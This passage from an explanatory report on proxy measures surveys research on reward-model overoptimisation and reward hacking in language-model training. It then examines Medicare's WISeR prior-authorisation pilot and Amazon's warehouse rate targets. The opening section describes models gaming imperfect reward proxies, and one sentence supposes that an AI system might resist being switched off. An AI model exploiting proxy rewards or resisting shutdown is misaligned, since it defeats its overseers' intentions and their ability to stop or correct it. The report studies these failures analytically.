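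Larger proxies and more data raised the gold score and reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Gao and colleagues noted that well-behaved independent noise could only slow the rise of the gold score, so the fall must have some other cause, such as heavier-tailed errors. The main weakness of the design is that the gold model is not a person, so the experiment cannot detect anything that people care about but the gold model does not measure.

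*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for a known bias towards long answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that overoptimisation persists across all the main methods.

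*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which an imperfect proxy can produce improvement followed by decline, steady improvement, immediate decline, or decline followed by recovery. For instance, a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount is inaccurate but harmless, because it ranks the answers correctly.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) connected these experiments with the theory of tails. Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence to keep the trained model close to the original. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an enormous reward under this penalty while being no more useful than before training. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, loosening the penalty allows usefulness to grow without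 limit. They examined the scores that two open reward models gave to thousands of texts and found them mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but they think the errors in practice are probably not independent of usefulness.

The newest of these studies, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, makes the amount of data part of the formula. If $N$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, the best attainable gain is roughly proportional to

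$$\sqrt{\min\{\log N,\; K\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log N$, the data cannot support any more improvement. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising $K$ by only about 2.3. By this formula, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take about a trillion comparisons. The theory assumes that the quality of answers follows a normal distribution. In experiments with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

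### Changing the proxy, using several, and stopping

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is to prevent the optimiser from changing the unmeasured features. With beauty fixed, maximising happiness from $(3, 3)$ raises true utility to 6.58, and from $(2, 2)$ to 6, so both become clear gains. However, it is difficult to hold a feature constant without being able to measure it.

They also consider changing the proxy along the way. They define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the extra true utility that a little more spending on it would buy:

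$$\frac{\partial u / \partial s_i}{\partial c / \partial s_i}.$$

At $(4, 2)$, spending on beauty raises true utility four times as much as spending on happiness, so the proxy should switch to beauty. If the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive features, and everything else stays fixed, the process converges on the best possible state. Neth objects that this requires someone to eventually measure every feature and to know how much each contributes to true utility. Anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The proof also assumes Compactness. Neth still accepts that replacing a proxy from time to time can help.

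Using several proxies at once works well against some failures but doesn't help with others. Suppose the employer with the clerical errors marks every test twice, independently, and uses the lower score. An applicant then needs two errors to benefit, which happens about once in a million, so the problem almost disappears. But ten measures of happiness would still leave beauty at zero. Neth makes the same point, that a set of proxies can miss whatever none of them measures. Majka and El-Mhamdi think that combining proxies could be key to making AI systems safer, but leave how to do it to future work.

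The remedy Neth finds most plausible is to stop when things get worse, build a better proxy if possible, and start again. This requires a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling, but doesn't require measuring it. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and the formula of Aouad and colleagues suggests how far to optimise with a given amount of data. Stopping doesn't guarantee an improvement, since a bad proxy can do harm from the first step. Somebody also has to notice the decline in time, which is hard when the effects are delayed or when a disaster or an adversary could equally explain it. Institutions may have legal reasons to carry on, and an AI system might resist being switched off.

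Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the goal or the distribution of the errors. They therefore want a limit on optimisation with a safety margin. They also call the strong regime a plausible default. The theorems do not establish this, since not knowing how heavy a tail is gives no reason to think it heavy. The case for a margin can hold without that claim if stopping too soon loses less true utility than stopping too late, as it does in Neth's example. There, an optimiser that starts at $(2, 2)$ and stops when happiness reaches 3, halfway to the peak, gains 1 unit of true utility, four times as much as one that runs to the end.

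## Health care: spending as the measure of need and of waste

### An older case: predicting costs to find the sick

In the 2010s many American hospitals and insurers ran programmes that gave patients with the most complex health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places were limited, so they bought software to choose the patients. They wanted to find the people who needed more care, but one widely used product predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the coming year. Cost was a sensible first measure to try, because sick people generally cost more to treat and insurers already have the bills.

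*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) checked the product's scores against medical records at a large academic hospital. It compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

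The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty keeps some insured people from seeing a doctor, for example because they can't get time off work, and that doctors treat Black patients differently and Black patients trust doctors less. Bills record only the care people receive, so someone who needs treatment and goes without it looks healthy when spending is used to measure need.

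To see how much this mattered, they simulated replacing the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

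Nobody had gamed this proxy. Patients had no practical way to raise their scores, and the manufacturer gained nothing from the error, which is probably why a better target helped so much. The new target, a count of diagnoses, is also a proxy. Someone who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses, so the count probably still understates the needs of people with the least access to care.

New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, soon after the study came out. In 2021 Obermeyer, Mullainathan (also an author of the study) and others published a playbook asking health organisations to write down what they want an algorithm to predict alongside what it actually predicts. A 2024 federal rule barred health organisations that receive federal money from discriminating through such tools, and required them to look for tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age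 or disability. Checking the inputs of Optum's software for race would have missed its fault, which was in what it was built to predict.

### How the WISeR pilot works

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, is testing a scheme that uses spending as a measure of waste. Most patients in traditional Medicare have never needed advance permission for a treatment. Private insurers, including the Medicare Advantage plans that many older people choose instead, routinely require this permission, called prior authorisation. The doctor sends in the patient's records, and the insurer decides before the treatment whether to pay for it.

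On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorisation in traditional Medicare's history. The model covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some of the states, skin substitutes for wounds that will not heal. In each state, one technology company handles the reviews.

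A doctor can ask for approval first or go ahead with the treatment, in which case the same company will review the claim before Medicare pays, and the doctor might not get paid. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, companies should answer most requests within three days, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient. The pilot leaves out emergency care and services that patients can receive only as hospital inpatients. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. If Medicare later refuses the claim itself, both doctor and patient can appeal.

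AI can approve a request without a human, and CMS wants automatic approvals wherever possible, but a licensed clinician must review every refusal. This should protect patients by making refusals slower and more expensive than approvals. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes critics' argument that clinicians with heavy workloads often defer to the software, a tendency called automation bias. The rule can't guarantee independent judgement, because a clinician satisfies it whether they overrule the software once in ten cases or once in a thousand.

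### What a denial pays

CMS pays the regional contractors that process ordinary Medicare claims for the cost of their reviews, so they earn no more by refusing a claim than by approving it. It pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending they avert. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists the four parts of the formula but gives no percentages. If the discount comes off the benchmark, as the name suggests, the payment for a refused request is

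$$\text{payment} = B \times (1 - d) \times r \times q.$$

The regional benchmark $B$ is the average amount Medicare spends when a patient in that area has the service. The discount $d$ removes part of it, the payment rate $r$ is the company's share of the rest, and the quality adjustment $q$ depends on how accurate and prompt the company's decisions are. If the doctor has already treated the patient, CMS replaces $B$ with the amount Medicare would have paid for the refused services.

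Reports differ on the company's share. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, put it at up to 20 per cent when it sued CMS for the pilot's records. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, a later account of the released records on the advocacy site HEALTH CARE un-covered, puts it at up to 25 per cent.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the benchmark for an injection is $1,000, the discount is 10 per cent, the payment rate is 20 per cent, and the company has a perfect quality score, so $q = 1$. The company earns $1,000 × 0.9 × 0.2 = $180 for each refusal that stands. Each request costs the company $30 to process, and each refusal costs another $40 for the clinician's time.

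| What the company does | Payment | Review costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | $0 | $30 | −$30 |
| Refuses, and the doctor gives up | $180 | $70 | +$110 |
| Refuses, then refuses a resubmission | $180 | $140 | +$40 |
| Refuses, then approves a resubmission | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| Refuses, and loses on appeal | $0, after CMS takes back any payment | $70 | −$70 |

The company loses money on every approval, including correct ones, and can profit only from refusals. But resubmissions discourage careless refusals, because CMS pays only once per patient for a given service and the company bears the cost of each new review.

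Whether that is enough depends on how often doctors persist. Let $p$ be the chance that a refused request succeeds when the doctor resubmits it, and assume that otherwise the doctor gives up. Refusing then earns $110 - 210p$ dollars on average, while approving loses $30, so refusing is more profitable whenever $p$ is below two-thirds. Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that defends prior authorisation, notes that nobody appeals 88 per cent of denials in existing schemes, and takes this as evidence that the denials were mostly right. But people also give up because appeals are tiring, and under WISeR's formula the company would keep its payment whether or not the denial was right.

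The quality adjustment is meant to correct this, but according to the EFF, the released reporting guide shows that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. In the example, a 10 per cent cut reduces the payment from $180 to $162 and the break-even point from about 67 to 64 per cent. The cut applies to all the company's payments, so it would lose $18,000 on 1,000 justified refusals, but about 148 additional wrongful refusals that nobody challenged would make up the loss. A fine for each overturned refusal would have much more effect. With a $500 fine, refusing would be profitable only if fewer than about 20 per cent of refusals were later overturned.

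CMS has stronger sanctions outside the formula. It can demand a corrective plan, withhold payments, or remove a company from the pilot, and a company that expects years of income has reason to fear removal. These sanctions work only if CMS notices errors and is willing to act on them. Despite these sanctions, the agency's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

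Efficient health care ordinarily means getting the same health for less money, but averted spending measures only the money. If a $1,000 injection would bring relief that a patient values at $3,000, refusing it is a $2,000 loss by the Kaldor-Hicks test, but the benchmark still counts a $1,000 saving. The benchmark also omits the patient's pain and the doctor's time on the phone. CMS would answer that the proxy is narrower than savings in general, because CMS pays only for refusing care that fails Medicare's existing coverage criteria. That is true on paper, but the company that decides whether a request meets the criteria is also paid for refusing it.

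### The case for the pilot

WISeR's payment scheme is easier to defend when compared with the incentive it offsets, because it at least gives the companies a reason to look for unnecessary care. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service they provide, so a doctor who gives an unnecessary injection earns more than one who advises exercise. The volume of services is also a poor proxy for health. In a legal decision on the pilot, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (Congress's watchdog agency) cites an earlier finding that claims processors manually reviewed fewer than 1 per cent of claims.

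The sums are large, although estimates vary with the definition. The National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) puts Medicare's spending on low-value services at about $5.8 billion in 2022. *Medicare Program Integrity*, from the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports $34 billion of improper payments in traditional Medicare in 2026, or 7.3 per cent of its payments. Many improper payments involve missing paperwork for legitimate care, so the $34 billion is not an estimate of fraud or useless treatment.

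Refusing a treatment can also be good for the patient. CMS points to the pain, bleeding and infection that unnecessary procedures cause, and says it chose services with public coverage criteria and a record of abuse. CMS is not changing those criteria or what Medicare pays. It also plans to exempt doctors whose requests it consistently approves, which would reduce the burden on careful doctors. Payment by results has a precedent in Medicare, which already pays recovery auditors a share of the overpayments they find. These auditors review claims after Medicare has paid, though, so their mistakes do not delay treatment.

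Skin substitutes made up 83 per cent of the spending that CMS wants to control through its WISeR pilot in 2024. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) found that traditional Medicare's spending on them grew from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, while combined spending on the pilot's other services barely rose. Federal inspectors had reported unusual billing and several cases of fraud involving skin substitutes.

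But KFF also found that this growth came mostly from prices. The average cost each time a patient received a skin substitute rose from $2,300 to $21,200. At the 2019 price, the same treatments would have cost about $1.1 billion in 2024. Prior authorisation has no direct effect on prices. On the day WISeR began, CMS introduced a nationwide flat rate of about $127 per square centimetre, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. CMS expected this to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90 per cent, which would address most of the problem that made the pilot look necessary.

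This could also distort the companies' payments. CMS can set benchmarks from either historical or comparison prices. With the example's invented rates and a benchmark of $21,200, the company would earn about $3,800 for refusing a treatment that now costs Medicare very roughly $1,800. CMS could avoid this by using comparison prices for skin substitutes.

The other services cost traditional Medicare about $2 billion nationwide in 2024. The six states had about a fifth of the patients, so spending there was probably around $400 million. If the pilot cut that by 15 to 20 per cent, Medicare would save $60 million to $80 million a year before paying the companies. That is a useful sum, but a small share of the roughly $230 billion Medicare spends each year on the part of the traditional programme that covers these services.

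### What happened in the first months

The best evidence so far on the use of care comes from a study by Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University, published in the medical journal JAMA in October. According to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), they used a database of more than 310 million patient records to compare how use of the targeted services changed between 2024–25 and the first half of 2026 in the six WISeR states and in the rest of the country. After subtracting the change elsewhere, they found that back injections in the WISeR states fell by 15.0 per cent and the other targeted services by 19.5 per cent.

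The pilot very likely caused most of this drop. According to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*, procedures that CMS had planned to include but then left out did not really decline. A general fall in such care would probably have affected them too. Neprash says they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The number of injections would fall, and this would look like savings, whether the pilot blocked only wasteful care or blocked care regardless of need.

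Other records show that the administration was poor at first. Letters from CMS to four of the six companies between January and March became public through the EFF's lawsuit. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, describes them for Newsweek:

- **Genzeon (New Jersey)** had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days.
- **Zyter (Arizona)** had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients, as far as CMS could tell.
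- **Virtix Health (Washington)** had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the pilot's guidance.
- **Innovaccer (Ohio)** had still not opened its online portal after CMS extended the deadline by a month, and CMS threatened to withhold payments.

Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a compressed start, since it had joined about a month after the others, and said these had not affected clinical review. The release contained no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

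Doctors and hospitals reported delays for patients. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals said that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two. The sample is small and the hospitals dislike the extra work, but the records give their reports some support. EFF found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. In the feedback on Innovaccer, one doctor described three patients with spinal fractures crying because no answer had come.

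Approval rates are harder to interpret. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that federal and company officials estimated that 62 per cent of requests in Texas succeeded on the first try. That figure doesn't measure how many patients eventually went without treatment. The Texas company, Cohere Health, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals, never to deny care. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that CMS expected early results to differ from those in Medicare Advantage, and that approvals should rise as doctors learn which documents to send.

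### The incentive or the rushed start

These problems have two plausible causes. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it, despite warnings from doctors and at least one company, and it pays companies for refusals. If the rush caused most of the harm, the harm should fade as the systems improve. If the payments did, better software could make things worse by helping companies identify the refusals least likely to be challenged.

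The clearest evidence that the launch was rushed comes from Ohio. About a month beforehand, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was neither complete nor fully tested, and that it would automatically approve every request until it was ready. A company earns nothing from approvals, so the desire to profit from refusals is unlikely to explain this plan. Doctors in Ohio still complained in March of waits that lasted weeks. Profit is also unlikely to explain New Jersey's unsent letters, because leaving decisions in a queue earns no payment by itself and risks a lower quality score. PYMNTS traces some of the delays to portal failures in Ohio and billing mismatches in Arizona rather than to the AI.

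The incentive is a more plausible explanation for the refusals in Washington. According to the EFF, Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, and two companies together refused more than 20,000. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that later in the year CMS ordered Virtix to produce a corrective plan for missing its deadlines. But refusals for missing paperwork would also be common at a rushed start. If the doctor then sends the missing page and the request is approved, the company has paid for two reviews and earned nothing, so a high refusal rate on first attempts could even reduce its profit.

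The timing of the fall in treatment is also ambiguous. According to Money Talks News, back injections were down roughly 21 per cent in the first quarter but only 9 per cent in the second, as one would expect if backlogs were clearing and doctors were learning the forms. The other services were down 21 per cent in the first quarter and still down 18 per cent in the second. That more persistent drop might reflect wrongful refusals or the reduction in waste that CMS wanted. Some doctors may also have stopped asking, and the formula pays a company nothing for requests that doctors don't submit.

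The letters are inconclusive. They cover only the first three months, and as Hanson observes, they do not establish that patients lost necessary care or show what happened to individual patients. In a better test, independent clinicians would review a random sample of refusals without knowing what the company had decided. If the error rate stayed high after the backlogs had cleared, and was higher for services with larger benchmarks, that would be strong evidence against the payment formula. CMS already audits the companies' decisions, so it could probably run most of this test.

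The rush and the incentive may also reinforce each other. A confusing portal makes doctors less likely to resubmit, which makes refusals more profitable in the worked example. A company could let this happen without planning it, simply because fixing the portal would cost money and leaving it alone would mostly waste other people's time.

### The GAO ruling and the pilot's status

In May 2026 the GAO decided that CMS should have submitted the notice announcing WISeR to Congress before the pilot began. CMS's parent department, Health and Human Services, had argued that the notice was only guidance and did not change Medicare's coverage requirements. The GAO replied that the notice effectively moved decisions on certain claims to new companies, whose technology and pay could affect which claims succeed. It did not find that the companies had wrongly refused care. The legal question concerned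 potential effects, and the GAO said the actual effects were still unclear.

The ruling allowed opponents to seek repeal under a law that lets Congress cancel recent rules without a Senate filibuster. Democrats introduced a resolution on 20 May, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, reports that the Senate defeated it 46 to 50 along party lines in July.

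Opposition has not been purely partisan. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved an amendment that would stop CMS from spending federal money on WISeR or any similar programme in traditional Medicare. The bill carrying the amendment stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running.

As of early December 2026, the pilot is still running, and CMS plans to continue it until the end of 2031. The temporary spending law expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to cut off its funding. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January, and Legal 500's *5 Things To Know About Healthcare Policy After The Midterms* (2026) lists blocking WISeR among House Democrats' priorities for their first 100 hours. A ban would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

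CMS may also expand the pilot. In a June 2025 planning document that the EFF obtained, CMS considered adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, but the CMS official in charge said in June 2026 that the agency was not considering any changes to the list.

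## Work: hourly rates in warehouses

Unlike medical spending, which is a poor measure of health, a warehouse scanner's count of items is almost perfectly accurate. Amazon, which employed 39 per cent of American warehouse workers in 2024, uses these counts to manage much of its warehouse work. If workers still get hurt because of the counts, inaccuracy can't be the main problem.

### How Amazon measures and enforces pace

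The most detailed account is *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (Senate HELP Committee, 2024), written by the committee's majority staff under its then chair, Senator Bernie Sanders. They interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from Amazon. Amazon calls the report selective and notes that 135 people are a tiny part of a workforce of more than 800,000.

Software tracks three numbers for workers at computer stations. The *rate* is the number of items they handle in an hour. *Takt time* is the average number of seconds between scans. *Idle time* is time when a worker is logged out without a valid reason, or logged in but inactive. In warehouses with robots, workers reported rate targets of up to 350 items an hour for storing and 450 for retrieving. The target for sealing small packages was 600 an hour, or one every six seconds, which comes to 5,400 in a ten-hour shift with an hour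 of breaks.

Amazon told the committee that each week it compares workers with others doing the same job at the same site, and may discipline the slowest 5 per cent. Repeated discipline leads to dismissal, which Amazon says is rare. In 2020 the rule applied only to people working at half the expected rate or less, but the committee could not establish whether that condition still applies. Workers can also be disciplined for idle time. One worker explained 48 idle minutes as several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes, including time to walk through the million-square-foot building, and issued a written warning for the other 34.

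Amazon says it has no fixed quotas. In its reply to the Senate report, it says its expectations depend on what the team at a site achieves in a given week, adjusted for factors such as the season. It therefore asks only for what most of the team has shown to be possible. This is less demanding than Taylor's method, which took a first-class man as the standard.

But if everyone speeds up to stay clear of the bottom, the team achieves more and Amazon can expect more, so the required rate can keep rising. A rule aimed at the slowest 5 per cent will pick out three people in a team of 60 however fast the team is, unless there is a second condition like the one from 2020. Li Andersson led a European Parliament mission to Amazon warehouses in Germany and Poland in October 2026. In The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP*, she complains that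 workers' reward for speed is having to work even faster. Amazon's managers told the mission that they do not monitor individual employees.

### What the count leaves out

Workers can do little to inflate a count of scanned items, so pressure to raise the rate mostly makes them work faster. Other things that take time suffer, as the theorem on unmeasured features would predict.

One worker had to average 13 seconds between scans over the whole shift, including time spent on stretching, toilet trips and machine faults. At that pace, a worker who takes ten minutes to go to the toilet misses about 46 scans, and has to scan every 11 seconds to make them up within the next hour. Fetching a ladder or waiting for a colleague to help with a heavy box also takes time away from scanning. Amazon's safety rules call for both, but workers told the committee that they regularly skipped them to keep up.

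Skill may suffer too, though the evidence for this is thinner. One packer's card divided her job into timed steps totalling 37 seconds a box, whether the box held one item or 30. A form used to check on packers included whether they read the screen in less than a second. Under such a system, workers get no credit for judging how to pack an awkward order or for patiently helping a new colleague. Amazon does track errors separately, so it doesn't ignore quality altogether.

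Amazon employs thousands of safety staff, and in 2021 it announced a plan to halve its injury rate by 2025. But the people who run a shift are held accountable every day for the number of packages moved and the cost per package. A strained back may take months to develop, and the worker may have moved to another job by then.

### The injury record

American employers must report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator, any injury that needs more than first aid. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) analyses these reports for 2024. The Center is a coalition of unions that wants Amazon's workers to unionise, but the figures come from employers. Amazon's warehouses had 5.9 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers, compared with 3.0 in other warehouses, and accounted for 56 per cent of the industry's serious injuries.

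"Serious" here covers both injuries that keep people off work and those that put them on lighter duties. Light-duty cases account for the whole difference. Amazon's warehouses had 4.9 of them per 100 workers, against roughly 1.5 at other warehouses, but had a lower rate of lost-time injuries. Across Amazon's warehouses and delivery sites together, lost-time injuries fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per 100 workers between 2020 and 2024, while light-duty cases rose from 3.3 to 4.5. Injuries may have become milder, or Amazon may have become better at finding tasks for injured people, but the totals don't show which.

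Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees. In 2023, these had 5.4 recordable injuries per 100 workers, while Amazon had 6.5. Amazon says the buildings in this comparison average 1,400 employees. But *Amazon Says Its Injury Rates Are Down* (Fanger, 2024) reports an analysis by a workers' rights group in which Amazon itself accounted for 79 per cent of employment in these large warehouses and 86 per cent of injuries. If hours are proportional to employment, its injury rate was about 1.6 times that of the other large warehouses, so the size of the buildings explains little of the gap. In delivery, Amazon had 6.3 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, below the industry average of 9.7.

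Amazon reports that the recordable injury rate in its American warehouses fell by 16 per cent in 2025 and has fallen by 39 per cent since 2019. The committee objects that 2019 was an unusually bad year, with a rate 24 per cent above that of 2017. Measured from 2017, the fall would be about a quarter, which is still substantial. If the Center's figure for 2024 also fell by 16 per cent, Amazon's rate for 2025 would be about 5.2 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 3.7 in other warehouses in 2024.

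These figures also depend on what gets recorded. The committee found that Amazon's first-aid staff often delayed sending workers to outside doctors, which can keep an injury out of the statistics. Amazon denies under-reporting. According to the Associated Press' *Amazon Prime Day is a major cause of injuries for warehouse workers* (2024), the company says a six-month OSHA investigation found no intentional or systemic errors.

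### Amazon's own studies of speed

In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, Amazon's injury rate fell 40 per cent below its 2019 level. Amazon had stopped disciplining people for slow work and was allowing unlimited unpaid leave. A team called Project Soteria examined data on about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks to find out why the rate had dropped. The team linked faster work to more injuries, and found that at some sites a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first written warning about speed. Every additional 15 hours of flexible leave was associated with a 15 per cent lower chance of reporting an injury.

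The team asked to keep the pause in discipline and to test more generous leave. Senior managers refused and asked for ideas that would reduce injuries without "negatively impacting rate/productivity". Soteria then calculated how fast people could work if injuries stayed constant. It calculated that workers in one retrieval job could handle 341 items an hour instead of 282, but only with full staffing and more than seven times as much unpaid leave. The committee found no evidence that Amazon adopted this plan.

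In 2022 Soteria proposed leaving a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each robot brought a worker the next set of shelves. Amazon asked another internal team, Core AI, to check the work. Core AI found that faster workers got hurt less: people averaging 250 items an hour had about half the injury rate of those averaging 100. Core AI suggested that slower workers might be frailer. It recommended against the trial of slower robots, and Amazon dropped it.

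Core AI admitted that its data did not follow people over time. Someone with a sore shoulder may slow down before reporting the injury, so slow work could be a symptom of injury rather than a cause. Core AI also had no data on the rates that managers expected, and conceded that high targets might make people rush and get hurt. But Soteria's result on warnings has a similar weakness, because a person already in pain may slow down and receive a warning before reporting the injury. Generous leave could also have reduced reports without preventing injuries, by letting sore workers stay at home.

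A third team, Project Elderwand, studied lower-back strain in the retrieval job. It set an upper limit of 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, when the average worker was handling 2,398. It estimated that keeping to the limit would cut the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1 per cent. The limit would also cut the number of items by 19.1 per cent, so the team may have assumed that risk falls in proportion. It also estimated that each additional 100 items raises injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent. If that is a relative increase, the same cut would lower risk by only 3 to 4 per cent. Amazon tried software meant to enforce the limit with breaks, but says the software did not work. The company did not impose the limit in any other way.

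In a small 2021 trial of job rotation at an Amazon warehouse in Washington state, muscle and joint injuries halved among workers who spent at least a quarter of the shift away from retrieval. Their speed fell at first from 300 to 260 items an hour, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. The trial covered only one site and produced about three months of data, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, the result suggests that some of the trade-off between speed and safety comes from how Amazon arranges the work, and that better arrangements could improve both.

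### How much speed explains

Amazon's best general argument is that its deliveries have become faster while injuries have fallen. But it also says deliveries are faster because it keeps products closer to customers and has removed steps, not because it pushes people harder. If so, the trend is weak evidence about what happens when a picker has to pick faster.

Comparisons with other companies don't isolate the effect of pace either, since Amazon's warehouses may also differ in layout, machinery, staff turnover and injury recording. Injuries jump during sales. The Strategic Organizing Center counted 1,032 serious injuries in the week of Prime Day in July 2024, about a third more than the week before. Part of that jump must come from longer hours. Amazon's internal data for 2019 and 2020 also showed the highest weekly injury *rates* during sales, but tired staff and crowded floors could contribute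 to those higher rates.

IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) describes a study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran of records from more than 150 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2019. They found 40 per cent fewer severe injuries at sites with robots, but 77 per cent more of the less severe kind. They also found evidence that faster, more repetitive work partly explained the increase. A plausible explanation is that robots take over dangerous lifting and leave people with quicker, narrower jobs. But Amazon did not choose the robotic sites at random, and the records are old.

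A judge in Washington state heard six weeks of evidence and threw out citations that regulators had issued to Amazon for ergonomic hazards. According to Amazon, the judge ruled that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, and the decision survived an appeal. The ruling counts against confident claims that the pace is hazardous, but it does not show that the pace is safe.

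Speed probably causes some of Amazon's additional injuries, but nobody outside the company can say how many. Amazon could find out by slowing the robots at randomly chosen sites for a few months and comparing injuries there with those at other sites. The trial it dropped in 2022 might have partly answered the question.

### The case for measured rates

The best evidence that measuring individual output raises it comes from other industries. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000) studied an American company that replaced car windscreens and switched from hourly pay to pay per windscreen. Output per worker rose by 44 per cent. About half of the increase came from the same people doing more, and pay also rose. The company made installers redo faulty work at their own expense, so they had an incentive to maintain quality as well as work faster.

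Amazon's system differs in that the Senate committee says workers who exceed their targets get no bonus or better chance of promotion, so most of the incentive is fear of falling behind. Amazon's internal evidence is weaker than Lazear's. According to a form for managers, people who used the optional games on their screens, which reward fast work, became 20 per cent more productive over time than those who didn't. But keen workers may be more likely to play, and Amazon denies that the games are meant to make people work faster.

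Measurement can also restrain favouritism. *Social Connections and Incentives in the Workplace* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2009) describes a British fruit farm where managers on fixed pay favoured workers they had social ties with. When the farm tied managers' bonuses to measured output, they focused on the most able workers instead. Similarly, an Amazon worker whom a supervisor dislikes can point to a good rate. But supervisors keep some discretion, as in the case of the worker who had 14 of 48 minutes excused.

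Lower prices are the hardest benefit to demonstrate. Handling more items per paid hour reduces the cost of each, and competition should push companies to pass some of the saving on to customers. It is unclear how much reaches them, and how much of that depends on workers handling a few more items an hour rather than on robots and well-placed warehouses. The strongest defence of hourly rates therefore supports measuring output and paying workers for it more than it supports disciplining the slowest few per cent.

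### Warehouse quota laws

California passed the first of the recent American laws on warehouse quotas in 2021. Employers must tell workers in writing how many tasks they must perform per hour and what discipline they could face for missing the quota, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million* (2024). RTTNews reports that the law, in force since January 2022, also bans quotas that prevent meal, rest or toilet breaks or compliance with safety standards. By December 2024, four states had laws requiring such disclosure.

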